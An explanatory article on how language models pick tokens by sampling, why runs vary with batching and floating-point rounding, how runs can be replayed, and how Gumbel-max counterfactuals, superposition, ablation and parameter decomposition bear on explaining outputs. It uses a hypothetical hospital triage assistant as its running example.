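# Randomness and distributed computation in neural networks: how far model outputs can be explained when health, safety and welfare are at stake

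## How a language model produces an output, and what explaining it could mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The program is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, whose settings a training process has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The reason behind an answer is hard to give because chance usually plays a part in the choice of each word, and because the odds come from billions of multiplications, none of which is a reason on its own.

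### From text to the next token

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol, and one special token marks the end of an output. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens for a recent mid-sized model.

The network uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every user and every question until someone trains the model further. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters. The network computes the activations layer by layer from the parameters and the input, so they change with the input. From the last activations, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Solar Open 2 computes 196,608 logits each time it adds a token.

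A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function has to turn the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over all tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version with a temperature:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can choose. Raising the temperature makes the output more varied and less predictable.

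In a simplified example, a hospital's triage assistant reads a patient's message and answers with one of three tokens: "emergency", "clinic" or "home". A real vocabulary would have thousands of others. If the logits for one patient are 2, 1 and 0, then at temperature 1, raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third column below. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A gap of one makes a token 2.72 times as probable as the next at temperature 1, and 7.39 times as probable at temperature 0.5.

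| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.731 |
| clinic | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.269 |
| home | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

The last column shows top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling. The program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, deletes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, "emergency" and "clinic" together reach 0.910, so the program deletes "home". Dividing 0.665 and 0.245 by 0.910 gives 0.731 for "emergency" and 0.269 for "clinic".

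The model's next token is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the draw as a fixed function of the probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1, so that number is the only source of randomness in the step. The range from 0 to 1 is divided among the tokens, and each gets an interval as long as its probability. At temperature 1 and without truncation, "emergency" runs from 0 to 0.665, "clinic" from 0.665 to 0.910, and "home" from 0.910 to 1, so a random number of 0.93 gives "home".

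The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This process repeats until the program draws the end token (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*). The whole process is called a run. Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so if an assistant that wrote longer answers started with "home", it would probably continue with advice on rest and fluids.

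*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) stresses the distinction between the model and the procedure that picks tokens. The trained model is fixed, but the same question can get different answers because the procedure can pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token each time. In principle it would always give this patient "emergency", although in practice the output can still vary.

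Holtzman and colleagues showed why random sampling is useful when they compared ways of choosing tokens on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Searching for the most probable continuation produced bland, repetitive text. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attributed to the tail of tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together come up too often. They proposed top-p as a middle course, since it samples at random but cuts off that tail. Newer models seem to need less truncation. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of settings for people who run that large Chinese model themselves, recommends random sampling at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which means no truncation, and a top-p of 0.95 for work as an agent.

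### Three meanings of "why did it say that?"

Suppose a patient has chest pain that is the start of a heart attack, and the triage assistant answers "home". The patient follows the advice. People will ask why the assistant gave that answer, and they may mean any of three things.

The run question is why this run gave this output. The output was "home" because the random number was 0.93, which fell in the range assigned to "home", from 0.910 to 1. This causal account is true, but it would satisfy nobody at the hospital because it includes nothing about the patient.

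The probability question is how probable each possible output was. The answer is the output distribution: 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a hundred patients sent the identical message, about nine of them would get "home". For a one-token answer, the softmax gives these figures directly. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability below 0.7%. The probability of one exact wording is therefore of little use to a hospital, which needs the combined probability of all the answers that would keep the patient at home. Nobody can list all those answers, since Solar Open 2's vocabulary allows more than 38 billion sequences of just two tokens. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) face the same problem with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They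 call the full distribution intractable and estimate what they need by generating text many times and counting the results.

The mechanism question is what computation turned the patient's message into logits of 2, 1 and 0. Three networks could behave identically for this message even though one might compute the logits from the description of the pain, another from the patient's age, and a third from the spelling.

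An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. The random number 0.93 does not show how the network handled the message, and the figure of 9% does not explain why this patient was among the nine. Nor does the 9% determine whether a temperature of 0.5 would have helped this patient, and here the gap between the run question and the probability question is easiest to miss. With the tokens in the order used so far, 0.93 falls on "clinic" at the lower temperature. Another program could have the same probabilities at both temperatures but put "home" first on the line, then "emergency", then "clinic". In that program, a random number of 0.05 gives "home" at temperature 1 and "emergency" at 0.5. Two assistants that cannot be told apart by counting their outputs can therefore give different answers to what the hospital would most like to know. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024)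 make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*: two causal models can agree on every probability, even after every intervention, and still disagree about what a particular past run would have produced. Only a description of the sampler itself can settle what that run would have produced.

The mechanism question is separate from both. An account of how the network computed the logits 2, 1 and 0 applies equally to runs that output "emergency" and runs that output "home". It also does not determine the probabilities, because the same logits give "home" a probability of 9%, 1.6% or zero depending on settings outside the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the model, which returns probabilities, from the system around it, which includes the sampler and any other tools.

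Output probabilities do not reveal the mechanism that produced them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose internal steps also match the network's own. Only the second is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. Two networks can give one patient the same probabilities but differ on the next patient, who has the same pain and better spelling, because the logits change in one network and not in the other. Greedy decoding does not solve this problem, since a network that answers "emergency" every time for the same patient may still be doing so because of the spelling.

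Asking the assistant to explain its decision runs the same process again on a new input. Such explanations are often plausible, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), but may be unrelated to the computation behind the original decision.

A single output can injure someone, and the people who approve a system have seen only a few of the outputs it could give. *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes that an interface which shows one output hides the distribution behind it. A tester who submits the patient's message ten times has a 39% chance of never seeing "home". Engineers and clinicians with a professional duty to protect public health, safety and welfare need to know the probability of "home" before release, so that they can estimate how many patients the assistant would misdirect. They also need to understand the mechanism, so that they can judge whether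 a repair will work for patients whose messages nobody tested. The family of the man who stayed at home will want an explanation of the particular run that produced his answer.

### Complete and partial explanations

A complete explanation of that one "home" would have to include everything that affected it: the full input, including any instructions the hospital had placed before the patient's message; the parameters; the temperature and top-p; the sampler and its random number; and any filter that acted on the output afterwards. To explain the mechanism, it would also have to include every operation between the input and the logits. Such a record is possible in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the network's part of it the "straightforward explanation", a trace of the whole computation that amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this result.

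The full trace is too long for a person to read. DeepSeek states that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) shows how to count a network's multiplications from the dimensions of its parts, which comes to roughly one per active parameter, plus others that grow with the length of the text. That is about 49 billion multiplications per token. At one per second, a reader would need about 1,550 years to read the trace of the word "home". In the much smaller Solar Open 2, the final step from activations to logits alone takes 805 million multiplications.

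A reader who followed every step would have a correct list of products and sums but still not know whether the chest pain affected the output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they had every weight and operation of the networks they worked with, yet nobody they knew felt they grasped how the processing worked. They argue that they lacked a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose, and a person who knows those rules understands the game better than someone who has a list of every game.

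Any explanation short enough to read will leave things out. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls an interpretation complete when every component of the model has an explanation that a person can understand, and partial when only some do, and it reports that interpretations are partial in practice. It proposes scoring an interpretation by adding its length to the length of the corrections someone would need to recover the model's exact behaviour from it. The full trace needs no corrections but is too long to read, while a short explanation such as "The logits follow the severity of the symptoms" would need a very long list of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same tension in a stricter setting, where researchers convert an explanation into a proof that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Shorter proofs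 tend to give looser guarantees, and a good explanation improves that trade-off.

Researchers disagree about whether good short explanations of large networks can exist. Landgrebe (2022) argues in *Certifiable AI* that they cannot, because people can only follow causal models with a few variables and these networks have billions of interacting terms. In his view, what passes for explanation is interpretation, which gives a subjective sense of meaning but no causal understanding. He would rather certify systems by specifying and testing them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, but they call this a conjecture and concede that their field's project is intractable unless it is true.

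Landgrebe's argument from size seems too quick, since the tic-tac-toe list is also long, yet a short rule can generate it. Lillicrap and Kording give a better reason for doubt, which is that much of what a capable network has learned consists of particular facts. No short rule generates facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Medicine seems to depend more on facts like these than on short rules.

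How detailed an explanation must be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a fairly rough explanation to be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but expect guarantees about a safety-critical system to require a far more precise one. An engineer can test whether spelling affects the triage assistant by correcting the spelling and checking whether the logits change. To guarantee that no patient with a heart attack will ever get "home", the engineer would need an explanation that holds for every message a patient might write.

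## Sources of randomness and whether a run can be replayed

The random number that led the assistant to send the patient home, 0.93, came from an ordinary computer program, so an investigator could in principle reproduce it and get the answer "home" again. This works only if the network also produces the same logits, and on a busy server it often doesn't.

### The random draw and its seed

Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the hospital had stored the seed, it could reproduce the 0.93.

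The seed alone is sometimes not enough to replay a run, because the generator's internal state changes with every draw. Chatzi and colleagues wanted to change a word in the middle of a finished answer and regenerate the rest with the original random numbers. Restarting from the seed would have matched the wrong numbers to the remaining tokens, so they stored the generator's state at every token. On shared servers, a standard sampling function can also return different tokens for the same request when it handles several requests at once. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, therefore lets each request have its own seed, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

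A fixed seed makes the choice repeatable but no less arbitrary, since about 9% of the seeds the hospital might have picked give this patient "home". Using one seed for everybody could make things worse. If every patient's draw were 0.93, everyone whose probability of "home" was above 7% would get "home".

### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the seed is irrelevant at temperature 0. The output can still vary because computers round.

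A computer stores activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals, although the exact answer is zero.

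Logits come from long chains of such sums, so adding in a different order can change their last digits. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one greedy decoding picks. Random sampling can also pick a different token, even with a fixed seed, because the boundary between "clinic" and "home" moves slightly and a random number close to 0.910 can end up on the other side.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the changing order in language models is mostly not caused by a chip's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable sequence, although this is a popular explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models, gave results identical to the last bit.

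The main cause is other users' requests, which a server processes in the same batch because this is faster. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives them to different cores and combines the subtotals. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces one such case through a program's code, where the batch size determines the number of parts and which numbers each one covers. A patient who writes at three in the morning can therefore get slightly different logits from one who sends the same message at noon.

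Other users can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-networks for one token can depend on what else the server is processing, partly because each sub-network has limited capacity.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

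The lab then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence for the lab's diagnosis. The fix made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software.

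The experiment counted different wordings of one answer, and wording may not matter much. Queens is in New York City, so both birthplaces are correct.

### How one token changes the rest

After the 103rd token, the two groups of runs were computing logits for different texts. New near-ties came up in each text, and the runs kept diverging until there were 80 different answers. Even if changes are rare, a long answer is likely to contain one. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change.

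The consequences can be much larger for agents, which work through a task in many steps, use tools such as search or a command line, and read the results before they continue. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of agents on 500 software repair tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The runs diverged before either had used a tool, so the likely cause is the arithmetic of the serving software.

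Temperature 0 delayed such splits but did not prevent them. For one agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. Overall scores did not become more stable, and one agent's share of solved tasks fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. A hospital that chooses temperature 0 to make answers repeatable may therefore get worse answers that still vary.

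Tools add variation that no model setting controls. A web page may have changed since the last run, or a command may time out because a machine is busy. Bjarnason and colleagues name tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation, but their experiment does not separate these from rounding, so it doesn't measure how much tools contribute. If the triage assistant looks up waiting times at nearby clinics before it answers, a replay the next day uses different waiting times and may give a different answer, even if the arithmetic is identical.

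### What serving systems offer in 2026

People who run a model on their own machines can now switch off most of the batch effect. vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a batch-invariant mode that is still in beta and may reduce speed, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. With a seed, this mode also makes random sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0. SGLang has a similar deterministic mode. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with it and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

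These modes work well on some models and badly on others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete sets of logits bit for bit. In one test they changed the batch around a request. In another they let the model write an answer token by token, then gave a separate copy of the system the prompt plus longer and longer beginnings of that answer, and compared the logits at the same positions. An investigator with a stored conversation would do much the same. The table shows how many comparisons matched on two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B.

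| System | Llama, batch changed | Llama, text fed back | Gemma, batch changed | Gemma, text fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

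The vLLM and SGLang rows all use the same software for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. With different attention software, SGLang's deterministic mode matched only 3 of 384 comparisons in the second test, even on Llama. Gemma 3 is not among the models that vLLM's developers list as tested, so vLLM's result on it is mainly a warning that repeatability holds only for combinations somebody has checked. A mismatch may also leave the chosen token unchanged. Vosti, which Qin and colleagues built, comes with machine-checked proofs that batching and reusing stored results cannot change a request's logits, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

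Few services work this way, probably mainly because it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes reducing the slowdown by keeping most of the fast kernels and padding every batch to the same shape. A slowdown of a third seems acceptable for a triage assistant that writes short answers. But a hospital that rents its model from another company cannot make that choice itself, and the company may be running several types of GPU with different software on each.

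### What a replay needs, and what it leaves out

Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if the same model, number formats, platform, prompt and sampler state always give identical logits. Most of what the hospital would have to log follows from that definition:

- the full input as tokens, including the hospital's own instructions and any documents the software added
- the exact version of the parameters and the number format the server used
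- the versions and settings of the serving software and its kernels, and the type and number of GPUs
- the temperature, the top-p value, the sampling method and, if the method uses one, the order of the tokens
- the seed, or the generator's state at each token
- the full text of every tool result, with the time
- the output tokens and their probabilities, to check the replay against
- without batch-invariant kernels, the make-up of every batch that included the request, how the server divided up the text and which stored results it reused

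The last item is the hardest to log, because in a mixture-of-experts model whose routing depends on the rest of the batch, the log would have to include other patients' messages. Exact replay on a shared server therefore more or less requires batch-invariant kernels.

If the log contains the output tokens, an engineer can take the easier option of feeding the stored text back through the network without sampling. The logits will usually differ from the originals only in their last digits. That should be close enough for studying the mechanism, but not for an auditor who wants to confirm, bit for bit, that a company ran the model it says it ran.

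Even a perfect replay only confirms that the hospital's log is accurate, because it returns the logits, the random number and the answer "home", which the log already contains. It doesn't explain the answer or show whether it was sensible. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still compute the wrong logits every time.

Replay makes controlled experiments possible. An engineer can change one sentence of the message or one part of the network and know that any difference in the output comes from that change, not from server load or a new random number.

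### What would it have said?

Suppose the family asks whether the assistant would have sent the man to the emergency department if it had given more weight to his chest pain. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that medical malpractice cases depend on a similar question, because proving fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the mistake. Running a corrected assistant with new random numbers gives its probabilities for future patients. Answering the question about this man requires a counterfactual, which keeps the randomness of his run and changes only the logits.

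Two groups, Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues, independently built counterfactuals for language models on a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The program adds a separate piece of random noise to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. The noise for token i is gᵢ = −ln(−ln rᵢ), where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, each token wins exactly as often as the softmax requires. The total for token i stays below a value x with probability exp(−exp(uᵢ − x)), where uᵢ is the logit. Multiplying the density of token i's total at x by the probability that all other totals are lower, and integrating over x, gives

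P(i wins) = ∫ exp(uᵢ − x) · exp(−Z·exp(−x)) dx = exp(uᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

This is the softmax at temperature 1. The next table uses the same noise, but a correction raises the logit for "emergency" from 2 to 2.5.

| Token | Noise | Original logit | Total | New logit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| clinic | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| home | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

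The original run gives "clinic", and the counterfactual run gives "emergency".

The sampler from the earlier triage example instead checks where a single random number falls on a line from 0 to 1. If that number is 0.80, the answer is "clinic" with both the original and the new logits, because "clinic" covers the range from 0.665 to 0.910 with the original logits and from 0.766 to 0.937 with the new ones. Yet both samplers give "emergency" the same probability, 66.5% before the correction and 76.6% after it.

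For the man who stayed at home, the difference is larger. His number was 0.93, and after the correction "home" begins at 0.937, so he would have got "clinic". He would have got it even though the correction lowered the probability of "clinic" from 24.5% to 17.1%, and only because "clinic" is next to "home" on the line. Of all the runs that originally gave "home", this sampler would move 30%, all to "clinic", while Gumbel-max sampling would also move 30%, but all to "emergency". The answer to the family's question therefore depends on the choice of sampler, a programming detail unrelated to medicine.

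Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition, called counterfactual stability, that rules out the odd result. An outcome may switch from A to B only if the change raised B's probability relative to A's. Here the probabilities of "clinic" and "home" fell by the same factor, so a switch from one to the other breaks the condition. Gumbel-max sampling always meets it. Ravfogel and colleagues add that, among samplers that add independent noise from one distribution to every logit and pick the token with the largest total, only those using Gumbel noise reproduce the softmax for three or more tokens. They accept that other kinds of sampler can be stable too. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-p truncation removes the guarantee of stability.

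Although stability is a good reason to build a server with Gumbel-max sampling, it is weak evidence that a particular server used it. SGLang's deterministic mode does draw its tokens with Gumbel noise, so an analysis that assumes Gumbel-max sampling matches the software there. On a server with a different sampler, the same analysis would misdescribe how the tokens were drawn.

If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can reconstruct plausible values from the text and the logits. For each token in the text, it draws that token's total (logit plus noise) from the distribution of the largest total. It then draws totals for the other tokens from distributions cut off below that value, and subtracts the logits to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is a range of counterfactuals with probabilities. For the man at home, that would be the 30% chance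 of "emergency", provided the server used Gumbel-max sampling.

They used this to check a method for editing facts inside a network. They edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to try to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences about the museum using the same noise as the originals. Only 54.6% of the new sentences placed it in Rome. Unrelated details also changed, including the founding date in one sentence, which went from 1308 to 1108. Chatzi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B for bias using people it had invented. The median income was the same for men and women, but changing a person's sex while keeping the noise revealed a difference not visible in the medians. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

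Holding the noise fixed works less well for long texts. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a sea captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentences stayed the same, but the ending changed from a lost crew to a reunion with a lost lover. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a student's text and uses it to control how closely a new version follows the original.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that fixed noise favours the same token even when its meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Keeping the same noise makes option 2 more likely, although the agent's first choice was cautious. They instead sort the possible actions by meaning, such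 as cautious or brave, and carry the meaning over to the new scene. Their method needs only samples from the model, but a person or another model has to choose the categories, and the result no longer shows what the sampler would have drawn. If the triage assistant wrote whole paragraphs, categories such as "told to seek urgent care" would probably help the family more than the exact wording. If the answer is one word and the log records the sampler and its random number, the hospital can compute what the man would have been told.

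## Why the reason for an output is spread across the network

An engineer who replays a run can change one part of the network and see how the output changes. How much this reveals depends on whether the parts correspond to reasons a person would recognize. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number. Ideally, the triage assistant would have one neuron for chest pain, one for age and one for bad spelling. The engineer could then explain the output "home" by listing the active neurons, and delete the spelling neuron if it was active.

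Some neurons respond to a single recognisable feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in an image classifier that detect curves. It reports that such neurons are rare in large language models, where most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers call these mixed neurons polysemantic.

### More features than neurons

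The usual explanation starts with features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as chest pain. A feature can span several neurons. In a layer with two neurons, the two activations are coordinates on a plane, and a feature can be an arrow pointing in any direction on it. If a message contains several features, the network adds their arrows together.

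Features stored along directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a layer with n neurons has room for only n such directions. If the directions only need to be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to store more features than a layer has neurons.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other. For the triage assistant, they could be:

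chest pain = (1, 0), fever = (−1/2, √3/2), rash = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the results. If the message mentions only chest pain, the activations are (1, 0). Reading chest pain gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. Reading fever gives 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −0.5, when it should give 0. The same error occurs for every pair, so each feature that is present lowers the readings of the others by 0.5. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

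| Symptoms in the message | Chest pain | Fever | Rash | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| chest pain and fever | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a patient has one symptom, the ReLU removes the interference. With two, the readings are half what they should be. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activations are identical to those of a patient with no symptoms, so they can't be used in later layers to distinguish the two patients.

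This is tolerable if the symptoms rarely occur together. If each appears independently in a proportion p of messages, two or more occur together in 3p² − 2p³ of messages, which is about 0.03% when p is 1%. A layer that gave two symptoms a neuron each and dropped the third would be wrong on 1% of messages, more than thirty times as often. By this count, sharing neurons causes fewer errors whenever each symptom appears in fewer than half of messages.

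Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

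Symptoms are not independent. Chest pain, breathlessness and sweating often occur together in a heart attack, and if a layer stored them in directions 120 degrees apart, they would cancel out in patients who have all three. Training probably separates features that often occur together, because storing them this way would cause frequent errors. It has much less effect on dangerous combinations that are rare in the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the related point that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

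A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues also describe networks with more than enough neurons for their features, in which the random starting point of training still put several features on one neuron. Some concepts in real language models take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, so representing each feature as one arrow is a simplification.

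Superposition can also make a feature hard to detect. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a named property. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one feature raises a neuron's activation and another lowers it. If both features are rare, a ReLU recovers each almost perfectly, but the best linear probe never accounts for more than half of the variation in either. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the feature.

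### What happens when an engineer deletes a part

In ablation, researchers switch off or replace part of a network to see what changes. The three-symptom layer shows why the result is hard to interpret. Setting its first neuron to zero erases chest pain but also lowers the reading for fever or rash, when either occurs alone, from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves chest pain intact but makes fever and rash indistinguishable, because either one alone now gives a reading of 0.25 for both. Deleting a single neuron from this layer cannot remove one symptom while leaving the other two unchanged.

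Larger parts of the network, such as attention heads, have the same problem, although it would be natural to assign each head a specific function. An attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for jobs shared between attention heads in a small language model with six heads per layer. One head in the second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head, but other heads in that layer do some of the same work. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one small part of the query parameters spanning several heads, attention to recent tokens fell sharply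 in all the heads that had been attending to them. Removing other parts made no visible difference.

The same head also helps to find the last comma, bracket or line break. Deleting it would impair both tasks but stop neither completely, because other heads also contribute to each. Two parts of the network may also push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one changes the answer but removing both does not. If an engineer deleted a head from the triage assistant and the probability of "home" fell from 9% to 4%, the engineer would know that the head affected the output for this patient, but not which of its tasks was responsible.

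### Splitting the parameters into pieces

Engineers build networks from neurons and attention heads, but training need not divide the computation along the same lines. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an optimisation procedure to search for better units in the parameters themselves, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

It begins with the weight matrices, the grids of parameters that turn one list of activations into the next. The method writes each matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

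W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

A rank-one piece only measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v, which gives a single number, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. The pieces and the remainder Δ always sum to the original matrix, and a penalty in training keeps Δ small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so features in superposition can in principle have separate pieces.

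A second neural network then estimates how much each piece matters for each token. This causal importance, g, runs from 0 for a piece the first network doesn't need to 1 for a piece it does. Training penalises the sum of these values to keep the number of pieces needed for each token as small as possible.

To test the estimates, the method multiplies each piece by a number m:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

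If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, then m equals r, and the piece may be present, absent or anything in between. The output distribution should stay close to the original whatever the values of r. The method tests this with random values and with an adversarial search for the values that change the distribution most. Training then adjusts the pieces and their estimated importance to keep the change small in both tests.

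A decomposition can produce the right output when all the unneeded pieces are removed at once, yet contain no information about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example with one invented piece for every text in the training data. Each piece is built to reproduce the right output for its text and is marked as the only piece needed there. With everything else switched off, the output is perfect, but the pieces are just a lookup table. The stricter test reveals the problem because pieces for other texts can stay switched on and spoil the output.

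The last ingredient is an extra penalty on pieces that many tokens need. Without it, one piece could combine two unrelated jobs.

### What the pieces explain in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are in the matrices they split. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Many pieces have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to words about time, like "December". Each piece is still large, containing between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers.

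The figure of 205 makes the decomposition look more exact than it is. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The results were worse in the adversarial test, where Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero when two output distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after the search had taken 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The method aims for pieces that can be removed in any combination, but it only partly achieved this.

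They doubt that complete robustness is desirable. In a network with superposition, computations that are not in use still add small errors, which mostly cancel. An adversary could make a good decomposition fail by keeping all the errors that push one way and removing the rest. This seems right, but as they acknowledge, it leaves them without a standard for how much robustness is enough.

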